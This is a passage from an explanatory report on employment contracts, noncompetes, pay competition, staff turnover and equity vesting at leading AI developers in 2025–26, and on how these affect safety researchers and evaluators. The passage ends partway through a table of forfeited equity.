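Some DeepMind staff in Britain also had a contract term that restricted their speech. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, published the clause the same day. The clause came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024 and, by his account, made no exception for legally protected disclosures.

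Other UK staff then checked their contracts and some found the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also stopped putting a lifetime ban into new contracts, though new recruits still may not disparage the company while they work there. It has not said whether it will amend existing contracts. Staff told the Washington Post that they wanted the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

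Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 already cancels part of the ban, because it voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who reported that a model could help someone make a weapon would have a good case, but one who wrote that Google had released a model too hastily would have a much weaker one. A promise not to enforce the clause leaves her relying on the company's word, as at OpenAI.

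### Reform in Britain

On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law so that noncompetes would no longer keep start-ups from hiring. Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) reports that he called it the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", a reference to the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs without a transfer fee when their contracts ended.

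The Budget of 28 October added little. The government said the reform would cover the whole economy. It planned to consult on other restrictive practices, then set out a detailed position in early 2027. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that ministers had not chosen between a ban, a cap on length and a salary threshold, or said whether existing contracts would change. Withers' *UK Autumn 2026 Budget* (2026) reported the same on 1 December. Any change needs an Act of Parliament, so the old law still applied to DeepMind's noncompetes at the end of 2026.

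In earlier attempts at reform, ministers asked for evidence in 2016, consulted in 2020 and announced a three-month cap on noncompetes in May 2023, but never introduced the cap. Some employers responded to the proposed cap by lengthening notice periods and using more garden leave, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026).

Employers could undo a new cap on noncompetes in the same way, by lengthening notice periods. A DeepMind researcher might have three months' notice, spent on garden leave, and a six-month noncompete that her contract shortens by the time spent on leave. She would wait six months in total. If Parliament capped noncompetes at three months, Google could put six months' notice into its contracts. Six months of garden leave would use up the whole noncompete, and she would still wait six months. *End the non-competes! Tech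 bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reported that 22 technology founders and executives, several from AI start-ups, asked ministers in an open letter of September 2026 to restrict long notice periods and garden leave as well as noncompetes.

Burnham also objected to workers being "held back and unpaid" while they wait. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) reads this as a possible sign that ministers may make employers pay for the restriction. Such a rule would help a hairdresser but hardly affect a DeepMind researcher who already gets full pay.

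Most employers that Mishcon de Reya surveyed preferred no change, and TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, warned in *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026) that the proposals could damage the competition and innovation they were meant to promote. More important for safety, the government's own paper says that employers might respond to a ban by sharing less information inside the company. If DeepMind worried that any evaluator could immediately join OpenAI, it might show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer able to notice a hazard.

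### California and the abandoned federal ban

A DeepMind researcher in California can resign and start at Anthropic the next day. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In 2023 the state extended the rule to contracts signed elsewhere. TechRepublic reported that some of DeepMind's UK researchers were considering a move to California for this reason. They would need a visa, and an English court might still enforce their English contracts.

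The United States has no national ban on noncompetes, and press reports that treat one as current law are wrong. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule against almost all noncompetes, to take effect that September. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August 2024, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The FTC still intends to act "aggressively" against individual noncompetes, according to Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*, but for most American workers, whether a noncompete is enforceable depends on state law.

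### Trade-secret suits as a substitute

Californian employers who cannot stop an employee from joining a rival can still sue over trade secrets the employee takes. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. The employer has to show that someone wrongly took, disclosed or used the secret, whereas a noncompete applies even to someone who leaves with nothing.

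xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested how far such suits reach. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and accused him of taking confidential files about its chatbot, Grok. The following month Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI and other rivals, pending the removal of any xAI material he held. The FBI was also investigating him. The employment lawyer Sarah Tishler described his position in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*. If he answered questions in the civil case, prosecutors could use his answers, and if he stayed silent, xAI could ask the court to draw conclusions from that. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it. Whether or not xAI can prove its allegations, the dispute cost him the job more completely than a twelve-month noncompete would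 have.

xAI had less success against the company that was hiring. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, and Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described no misconduct by OpenAI. Instead, she wrote, it had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She let xAI try again, then dismissed the new version for good on 15 June. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a candidate about past work, Lin held, is a routine part of hiring.

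Apple made more specific allegations when it sued OpenAI in July 2026 over the design of consumer devices. It named two former employees, one of them OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and alleged a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple also claims that more than 400 of its former staff now work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but using documents they took would be a problem. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in August, arguing that Apple had not properly identified its secrets. Apple urged the judge to refuse, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade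 Secrets Suit* (2026), and the judge had not ruled at that point.

An evaluator who changes employers in California can take her skill and general experience, but not her files. The hardest cases involve what she remembers. A list of prompts that defeat a safeguard is probably a trade secret even if she has memorized it. Federal law lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to report a danger that is legal.

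### What research on noncompetes has found

The best-known argument for California's refusal to enforce noncompetes is Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Gilson, a law professor, asked why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the cluster of technology firms around Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced noncompetes, while California had refused to since 1872. Gilson argued that Californian engineers brought know-how with them when they changed jobs, so each firm lost some secrets but gained from those of other firms. No firm would have chosen this, because each would prefer to hire freely and keep its own staff. The comparison covers only two regions, which also differed in their universities, customers and investors. If Gilson is right, free movement spreads both safety methods and dangerous capabilities between developers.

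*Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (2021), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, reports a survey of 11,505 people. About 18 per cent had a noncompete at the time, and 38 per cent had signed one at some point. Only about 10 per cent had negotiated over it. Around a third first saw it after they had accepted the job, when De Freitas's advice not to sign would have come too late.

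In a companion paper, the same three researchers found that workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and that those who did move were more likely to join a firm that did not compete with their old one. This held even in states whose courts do not enforce noncompetes. Many workers gave the noncompete as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, especially if they expected a lawsuit. A noncompete at DeepMind that might not be enforceable could therefore still keep staff from leaving, as long as they believe it is enforceable.

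Surveys of this kind cannot rule out that firms use noncompetes where people would have stayed anyway. Hawaii provides a better test, because it banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015 but left them lawful in other industries. *Locked In?*, by Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, found that the ban raised job mobility by 11 per cent, or from, say, ten workers in a hundred changing jobs to about eleven. It also raised the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. These effects are modest, and they may differ at DeepMind, where the clause comes with full pay and rivals offer far more than a 4 per cent rise.

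### Whether the restrictions kept people at DeepMind

DeepMind lost many prominent researchers in 2026 despite its contracts. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In June John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI. In August the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three others left to start a company. The data company Zeki estimated that DeepMind was still hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, but that was far fewer than in 2023.

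If Google DeepMind's noncompetes were meant to stop staff from leaving at all, they have plainly failed. But they may have delayed departures, and it is impossible to tell from the list of departures how many other people stayed because of them. Some of those who left, including Dean, worked in California, where Google could not have enforced a noncompete. Google also says it uses the clauses selectively, and it has not published which of the people who left had one.

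The noncompete clause can also make departures look later than they were. A researcher who resigned in September 2025 and waited twelve months would have appeared at her new employer in September 2026. Outsiders who track careers through public profiles might count her as a 2026 departure, although she stopped work at DeepMind a year earlier. The clause may also deter people from joining. A candidate who has read de Freitas's post might choose Anthropic instead, and DeepMind's ratio of hires to exits would then fall even if resignations did not rise.

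The five current and former staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Others objected to the shift from open-ended research to products. A waiting period addresses none of these reasons and may lower morale further. Most of the departures that made the news were of capability researchers, so they are weak evidence about evaluators. Evaluators probably get smaller outside offers and may be more willing to move to an institute that no noncompete covers.

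Google could answer much of the question from its own records. It employs similar researchers in London and California, and only those in London can have an enforceable noncompete. If London researchers resigned much less often than California researchers at the same grade and on the same projects, after allowing for differences in pay and visas, the contracts would be a likely reason. The records would also show how many people resigned, waited out the restricted period on full pay and then joined the competitor they had meant to join.

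## Competing pay offers and staff turnover, 2025–26

A waiting period can delay a researcher's move to a rival, but it does not stop the rival from offering more money. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 model received a lukewarm reception, Meta began hiring for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It had reportedly offered dozens of top researchers packages of seven to nine figures (Fortune, 2025), and it bought a $14 billion stake in the data company Scale AI to recruit its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI and Google responded with bonuses and other pay increases, while Anthropic refused to match individual offers.

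### What Meta offered

The most famous figure came from Altman, whose company competes with Meta. He said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". Lucas Beyer, one of three OpenAI researchers who joined Meta that month, called it "fake news" that he was getting such a sum, as Gerut (2025) reports in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta signing bonus*. Altman had a reason to exaggerate. A user on X suggested that he made the claim so that people with real offers from Meta would feel underpaid, and Beyer agreed that it was a "brilliant move".

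Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's claim dishonest in a leaked internal meeting. He accepted that some offers were very high but said they went only to a small group of leaders, according to The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025). He also said the money was "all these different things" and not a signing bonus. The commentator Siegler (2025) took this to mean that some packages might total about $100 million. Over four years, that would be $25 million a year rather than $100 million on signing.

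Press reports gave higher figures. Fortune (2025) described packages of up to $300 million over four years, and one of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called statements about $300 million packages false. The Wall Street Journal later reported rare offers of up to $1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

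Meta's own filings are more reliable evidence, though they cover different people. Its best-paid executive in 2024, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million, and the median employee received $417,400. If Pang's $200 million covers four years, Meta agreed to pay him about twice as much per year as Olivan received in 2024.

The form of an offer affects how long the recruit stays. Meta's packages typically combined a salary, a large signing bonus and shares that often vested immediately. Some also paid recruits for the equity they gave up by leaving their old employers, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The hypothetical evaluator in earlier sections had $1,000,000 of unvested equity and a net cost of leaving of $725,000. If a rival reimbursed all of that equity, she would gain $275,000 by resigning. But if her new shares vested immediately, she would lose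 little by leaving the rival a month later.

### Who accepted, and who left again

Beyer and two colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had set up OpenAI's Zurich office after OpenAI hired them from DeepMind in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that within days of their announcement, Meta hired four more OpenAI researchers: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Altman had just boasted that nobody of significance had accepted an offer. Fortune also describes an emotional internal memo that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in response to the departures.

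Meta eventually hired more than 20 of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 full-time staff, or less than 1 per cent. But they included Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, which makes Altman's boast hard to accept. Other candidates turned Meta down. One venture capitalist wrote on X that he had heard of three cases in which Meta lost candidates to OpenAI or Anthropic despite offers of this size, though this is hearsay.

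Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). The article also cites a Financial Times report that Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork, and that Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Stone replied that Zhao had held a leadership role from the start, but if that report is right, the pay that had recently drawn Zhao to Meta was not enough to keep him there.

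Start-ups had even more trouble keeping people. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and when that failed it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* describes similar trouble at Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded with about 20 former OpenAI colleagues. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta by October 2025.

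Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Metz left for Meta seven months later. According to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, nobody has reported what Meta offered him or what he gave up. Lilian Weng left in July, saying the role was damaging her health, and was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She then reportedly rejoined OpenAI.

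A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Shares in a young company are riskier pay, and staff may wait many years to sell them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were already discussing stock market listings.

### OpenAI's retention grants and shorter vesting

OpenAI was already paying to keep researchers before Meta's campaign. It reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites Reuters for these figures.

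In August 2025, just before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave a "special one-time award" to about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its full-time staff. Mezha's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees* lists the safety division among the recipients. OpenAI would pay the award in quarterly instalments over two years, in cash, shares or both. Top researchers would get several million dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*.

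Suppose the hypothetical evaluator gets $800,000 in eight instalments of $100,000, and the payments stop if she leaves. After a year she has $400,000 still to come, which she would lose by leaving, just as she would lose unvested equity. This raises her cost of leaving to $1,125,000.

Meta could afford to reimburse her for the lost instalments, but a government institute or a non-profit evaluator such as METR almost certainly could not. Retention grants may therefore strongly discourage staff from moving to the bodies that check AI developers, while doing little to stop moves between rich developers.

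*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut its vesting cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it would end the cliff. xAI reportedly made a similar cut in summer 2025. The news came from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks.

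The table shows how much equity a new evaluator keeps under each of the three policies if she resigns or the company dismisses her. It uses the example grant of $1.2 million, which vests at $25,000 a month.

| Time in the job | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0 | $0 | $75,000 |
| 7 months | $0 | $175,000 | $175,000 |
| 12 months | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

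Simo's reason applies to raising objections as well as to bold research. An evaluator who opposes a release in her third month and loses her job keeps $75,000 instead of nothing. The change also reduces the money she would lose by accepting another company's offer in her first year, so OpenAI gave up one means of retaining staff to make itself easier to join. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought start-ups in general were unlikely to follow.

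OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial data it had shared with investors. That average is about $6 billion divided by about 4,000 people, so a few very large grants could account for much of it. Accounts filed in Britain are better evidence because the company is legally responsible for them. OpenAI's UK subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on wages and about £168 million on equity awards, or roughly £2.32 million in total per employee, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

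OpenAI has also let staff sell some of this equity, buying $7 billion of shares in August 2026, according to Rahmoune (2026) in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*. An employee who has sold her shares, as Barnes had, has less reason to wait for the next sale.

### Amodei's refusal to match offers

Dario Amodei said in the summer of 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because that would compromise the company's principles of fairness. He argued that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg threw a dart and hit their name. He accused Meta of "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in the mission. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) quotes these remarks and names two engineers, Joel Pobar and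 Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left for Meta anyway.

The policy of not matching outside offers avoids giving staff a reason to seek them. But it risks losing the people whom rivals want most, and an employer can maintain it more easily when its own shares are rising fast. Amodei's explanation was that staff who believe in the mission will not leave for money, and he said that some had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg.

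Anthropic's success may have weakened that explanation. By August 2026, Amodei was worried that newcomers were joining for the money and not the mission, a source told Axios. Anthropic had become a popular place to work by then. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined in May, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

People also left Anthropic shortly before its planned stock market listing. Cat Wu, who ran product management for its coding tool, Claude Code, moved to OpenAI in November 2026, the third prominent member of that team to leave in ten days, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Some people speculated that leaving would let her sell her shares sooner than colleagues who stayed. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reports that she said this did not affect her decision. All three worked on a product, so their exits are weak evidence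 about turnover among safety staff.

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*, cites an engineer who said Google had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and had earlier raised pay while Meta was recruiting. Employees said this was not enough. One had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out.

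### Retention rates and hiring ratios

Two datasets compare the developers on different measures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate the retention rate, here the share of new hires still at the company two years later. Zeki used public information to calculate the arrivals-to-departures ratio, or hires divided by exits.

| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
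|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind ranks second on one measure and last on the other, partly because of timing. SignalFire (2025) followed people who had joined between 2021 and early 2023, and was published on 20 May 2025, just before Meta's campaign. Its figures are a useful baseline but cannot be used to measure the effect of the offers.

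If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic's 80 per cent retention over two years means that it lost about 11 per cent of the group each year, and OpenAI, with 67 per cent retention, lost about 18 per cent. These rates include dismissals. They also depend on people keeping their LinkedIn profiles up to date, and Pobar and Bakhtin had not changed theirs when Jackson wrote about their move to Meta. The figure for Meta covers the whole company, including sales staff and lawyers, because LinkedIn does not list its AI laboratory separately.

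SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the figure was nearly eleven times. It warned that some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. Zeki's later data also show movement from DeepMind to Anthropic. According to Nolan, 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

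Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Its ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a company is growing as well as on how many people leave. Because growth is hires minus departures, the number of departures equals the growth in headcount divided by one less than the ratio.

**Departures** = growth in headcount ÷ (ratio − 1)

Imagine that each developer starts the year with 1,000 research and engineering staff and grows at the annual rate Zeki gives for it.

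| Developer | Growth | Ratio | Hires | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 1,592 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 1,176 | 206 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 | 540 | 270 |

Anthropic's ratio is eleven times DeepMind's, but DeepMind loses less than four times as many people as Anthropic. If Anthropic's growth slowed to 27 per cent and the same 72 people left, its ratio would drop from 22 to less than 5. A newspaper could report that drop as a collapse in Anthropic's appeal, even though no more people had resigned.

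The example illustrates the method and does not measure attrition. Zeki's growth rates are yearly averages since 2022, while the ratios come from 2025 or a single quarter of 2026. DeepMind in particular may have grown more slowly than 27 per cent in 2026, in which case a ratio of 2 would mean fewer departures than the table shows.

### Safety staff in the figures

Neither dataset reports safety staff separately. Zeki counts an alignment researcher as a research scientist or a member of technical staff. It leaves out managers and non-technical staff, so it misses the heads of many safety teams and most policy staff. SignalFire reports a single rate for everyone at a company.

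A serious loss of safety staff could therefore be invisible in both. If one in thirty employees works on safety, as the Glass.ai estimate suggested, a company of 1,000 has about 33 safety staff. If 16 of them resigned in a year, the company would lose almost half its safety staff, but its overall retention would fall by only 1.6 percentage points.

A better measure would follow named safety staff over time, for example by checking how many of the people Glass.ai identified in early 2026 still work for the same developer two years later. The groups are small, so a few exits could change the result. At a developer with 80 safety staff, eight resignations would lower the retention rate by ten percentage points. The measure would also miss capability researchers.

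There is little evidence of what employers will pay for safety work. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, Artur Balabanskyy, technology chief of the software company TapForce, named AI safety researchers among the three most aggressively recruited groups, but that is one executive's impression. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Nobody can compare this with Meta's offers to capability researchers without knowing what the equity is worth.

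### Few employers and few candidates

The companies that train the most powerful AI models have been bidding against each other for the very few people who know how to do the work. They have done so even though economists usually expect pay to be low where there are few employers, because workers have nowhere else to go. Only a handful of companies can afford to train these models. In China, a recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thought that about a dozen could sustain heavy spending on it.

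The same happened in China on a smaller scale. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent. Top pay there reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, far below the sums reported at Meta.

Most technology workers face a different market. SignalFire found that the largest technology companies had cut their hiring of new graduates by more than half since 2019. Even successful companies have rarely paid their staff as much as OpenAI does. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, reports an analysis which found that OpenAI's average stock award was 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before they listed their shares, after adjusting for inflation. Stock pay was on course to take 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, against about 6 per cent at the other companies.

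Turnover was less unusual than pay. SignalFire considered OpenAI's 67 per cent retention normal for a large technology company, and Anthropic and DeepMind kept a larger share of their staff. So at least until early 2025, the leading AI developers were not losing staff unusually fast, though each departure may have harmed them more.

In *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, Renbarger and Weber (2026) doubt whether the new pay levels will last. A few researchers may account for much of a company's value, or investors may have been overpaying for AI companies in a bubble. Some researchers share this worry and told Axios that AI systems may soon do more of their work, which gives them a reason to take the best offer while they still have bargaining power.

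Pay does not explain every move. Researchers told Axios that they also want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their own technical approach. An observer quoted by Goldman (2025) argued that high pay will not keep people at a company that seems unstable or that their peers look down on. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. Several other things went wrong at DeepMind in the same period, so this is weak evidence that the rules caused people to leave.

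Principle probably matters more to safety staff than to most employees. Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, citing Google's deal with the Pentagon as the trigger, which a retention bonus would not have addressed.

Jan Leike's experience suggests that a researcher can criticise one AI developer and still be hired by another, though with so few employers, researchers might fear otherwise. Leike left OpenAI in 2024, publicly accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and soon joined Anthropic. But he was a well-known research leader, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. A junior evaluator who criticised the whole industry would have less reason to expect any of these companies to hire her.

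## Anthropic's equity, its stock listing and the cost of leaving

Anthropic could afford not to match Meta's offers partly because its shares were rising so fast. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $14.10 that September, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). In November 2026 the company listed on Nasdaq at $83. Many of its staff became rich on paper, but much of their equity had not vested, so resigning cost them far more than it would have a year earlier.

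The best evidence of what they hold is the registration statement Anthropic filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026. American companies must file one before they sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it.

### Options and restricted stock units

Anthropic's staff hold options as well as RSUs. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89. On 30 June 2026 their intrinsic value, which is the estimated value of the shares minus what the holders must pay for them, was $98.205 billion. Options worth $50.077 billion, or 51 per cent, had vested. If every holder had resigned that day, they would have forfeited the unvested options, worth about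 $48 billion.

Anthropic did not disclose how much equity a typical researcher holds, and a few people hold large amounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years. About 8.2 million of them were still unvested at the end of 2025. At the listing price, he would gain about $667 million on those alone.

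NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) describes two conditions on the RSUs. For most awards, employees had to work four years to earn the whole grant. The registration statement also had to take effect, which it did on 18 November 2026. Since then, employees have received the shares as they complete the required service.

On 30 June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of restricted stock unit (RSU) costs still to record for RSUs that staff had not yet earned. If it had listed that day, it would have immediately recorded another $2.9 billion for work already done. By this measure, staff had earned only about a ninth of their RSUs. Companies record RSU costs using the share price on the grant date, so the unearned RSUs were worth considerably more than $23.7 billion at $83 a share.

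Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five of its staff had worked there for 21 months or less. On a four-year schedule, none of them could have vested half of their first grant.

### Selling before and after the listing

In May 2025, while Anthropic was still private, it held a buyback in which only people with at least two years' service could sell shares, up to a fifth of their holdings and a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a much larger tender offer, completed in April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were among the sellers.

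Anthropic split each of its shares into ten on 17 September 2026, a date that extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026) also gives, so comparing the April and November prices without checking for the split could give a result that is wrong by a factor of ten. Forge's *Anthropic stock* reports that investors in the February 2026 funding round paid $259.14 a share, or $25.91 after adjusting for the split. The April tender price is therefore already adjusted, and the November price of $83 is 3.2 times as high. Those who sold in April together missed a further gain of about $10.3 billion. They had exchanged a risky holding for cash, but colleagues who saw them miss the gain may be slower to sell next time.

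The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed 17.1 per cent above the issue price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Staff could not sell all their shares then, because a lock-up releases them in stages. The table applies these stages to an employee with 10,000 vested shares, assuming the price stays at $83.

| When she may sell | Portion | Value |
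|---|---|---|
| From 19 November 2026 | 10% | $83,000 |
| After the annual results for 2026 | 35% | $290,500 |
| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by 17 May 2027 at the latest | Whatever remains, up to 55% | Up to $456,500 |

Press reports differ on when the second stage of the share release begins. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says it begins after the first quarterly results. According to Bercea's (2026) summary in *Anthropic IPO*, the final prospectus of 18 November places the large release of up to 1.7 billion shares after the annual results for 2026. Those will probably be Anthropic's first results as a listed company, which may explain the difference. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the shares can be sold from the second full trading day after the results are published.

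After the first two stages, most staff may sell only through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American securities rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling under it, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60, according to Mint. Companies usually apply these plans to senior executives and let other staff trade freely outside blackout periods.

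Anthropic's rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it may also help safety. Teresa Greenip, a financial adviser to Anthropic employees, said it could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff. Without the rule, a listed developer might hide a bad test result from most employees for fear that some would sell before the public knew. But an evaluator who sees such a result must stay exposed to the share price for another two months, so she has a financial reason to hope the news stays private until she sells.

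The lock-up covers both current and former employees. Cat Wu could not have escaped it by moving to OpenAI, though leaving may free a person from the rule on advance plans. Once the lock-up ends, former staff can sell their vested shares through a broker, whatever they have said about the company. Anthropic then no longer has the control over their sales that OpenAI once threatened to use against people who refused its exit agreement. OpenAI's staff still need the company to arrange most sales because it has delayed its listing, citing safety concerns (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

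Options complicate a resignation during the lock-up. American companies commonly give departing employees about three months to exercise vested options before they expire. Someone with 10,000 options at the average exercise price would pay $28,900 for shares worth $830,000. She might owe tax on the $801,100 difference before she could sell most of the shares, so she might have to borrow or stay until the lock-up ends.

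### What a resignation costs

Suppose a new evaluator joined Anthropic in April 2026 with RSUs worth $1 million at the tender price, or about 38,590 shares. The RSUs vest evenly over 48 months with a six-month cliff, so the first eighth vests at month six.

**Value given up** = original grant × fraction still unvested × growth in the share price

The table shows what she keeps and what she gives up, first at the April price and then at the listing price.

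| Leaves after | Keeps at $25.91 | Gives up at $25.91 | Keeps at $83 | Gives up at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $3,200,000 |
| 6 months | $125,000 | $875,000 | $400,000 | $2,800,000 |
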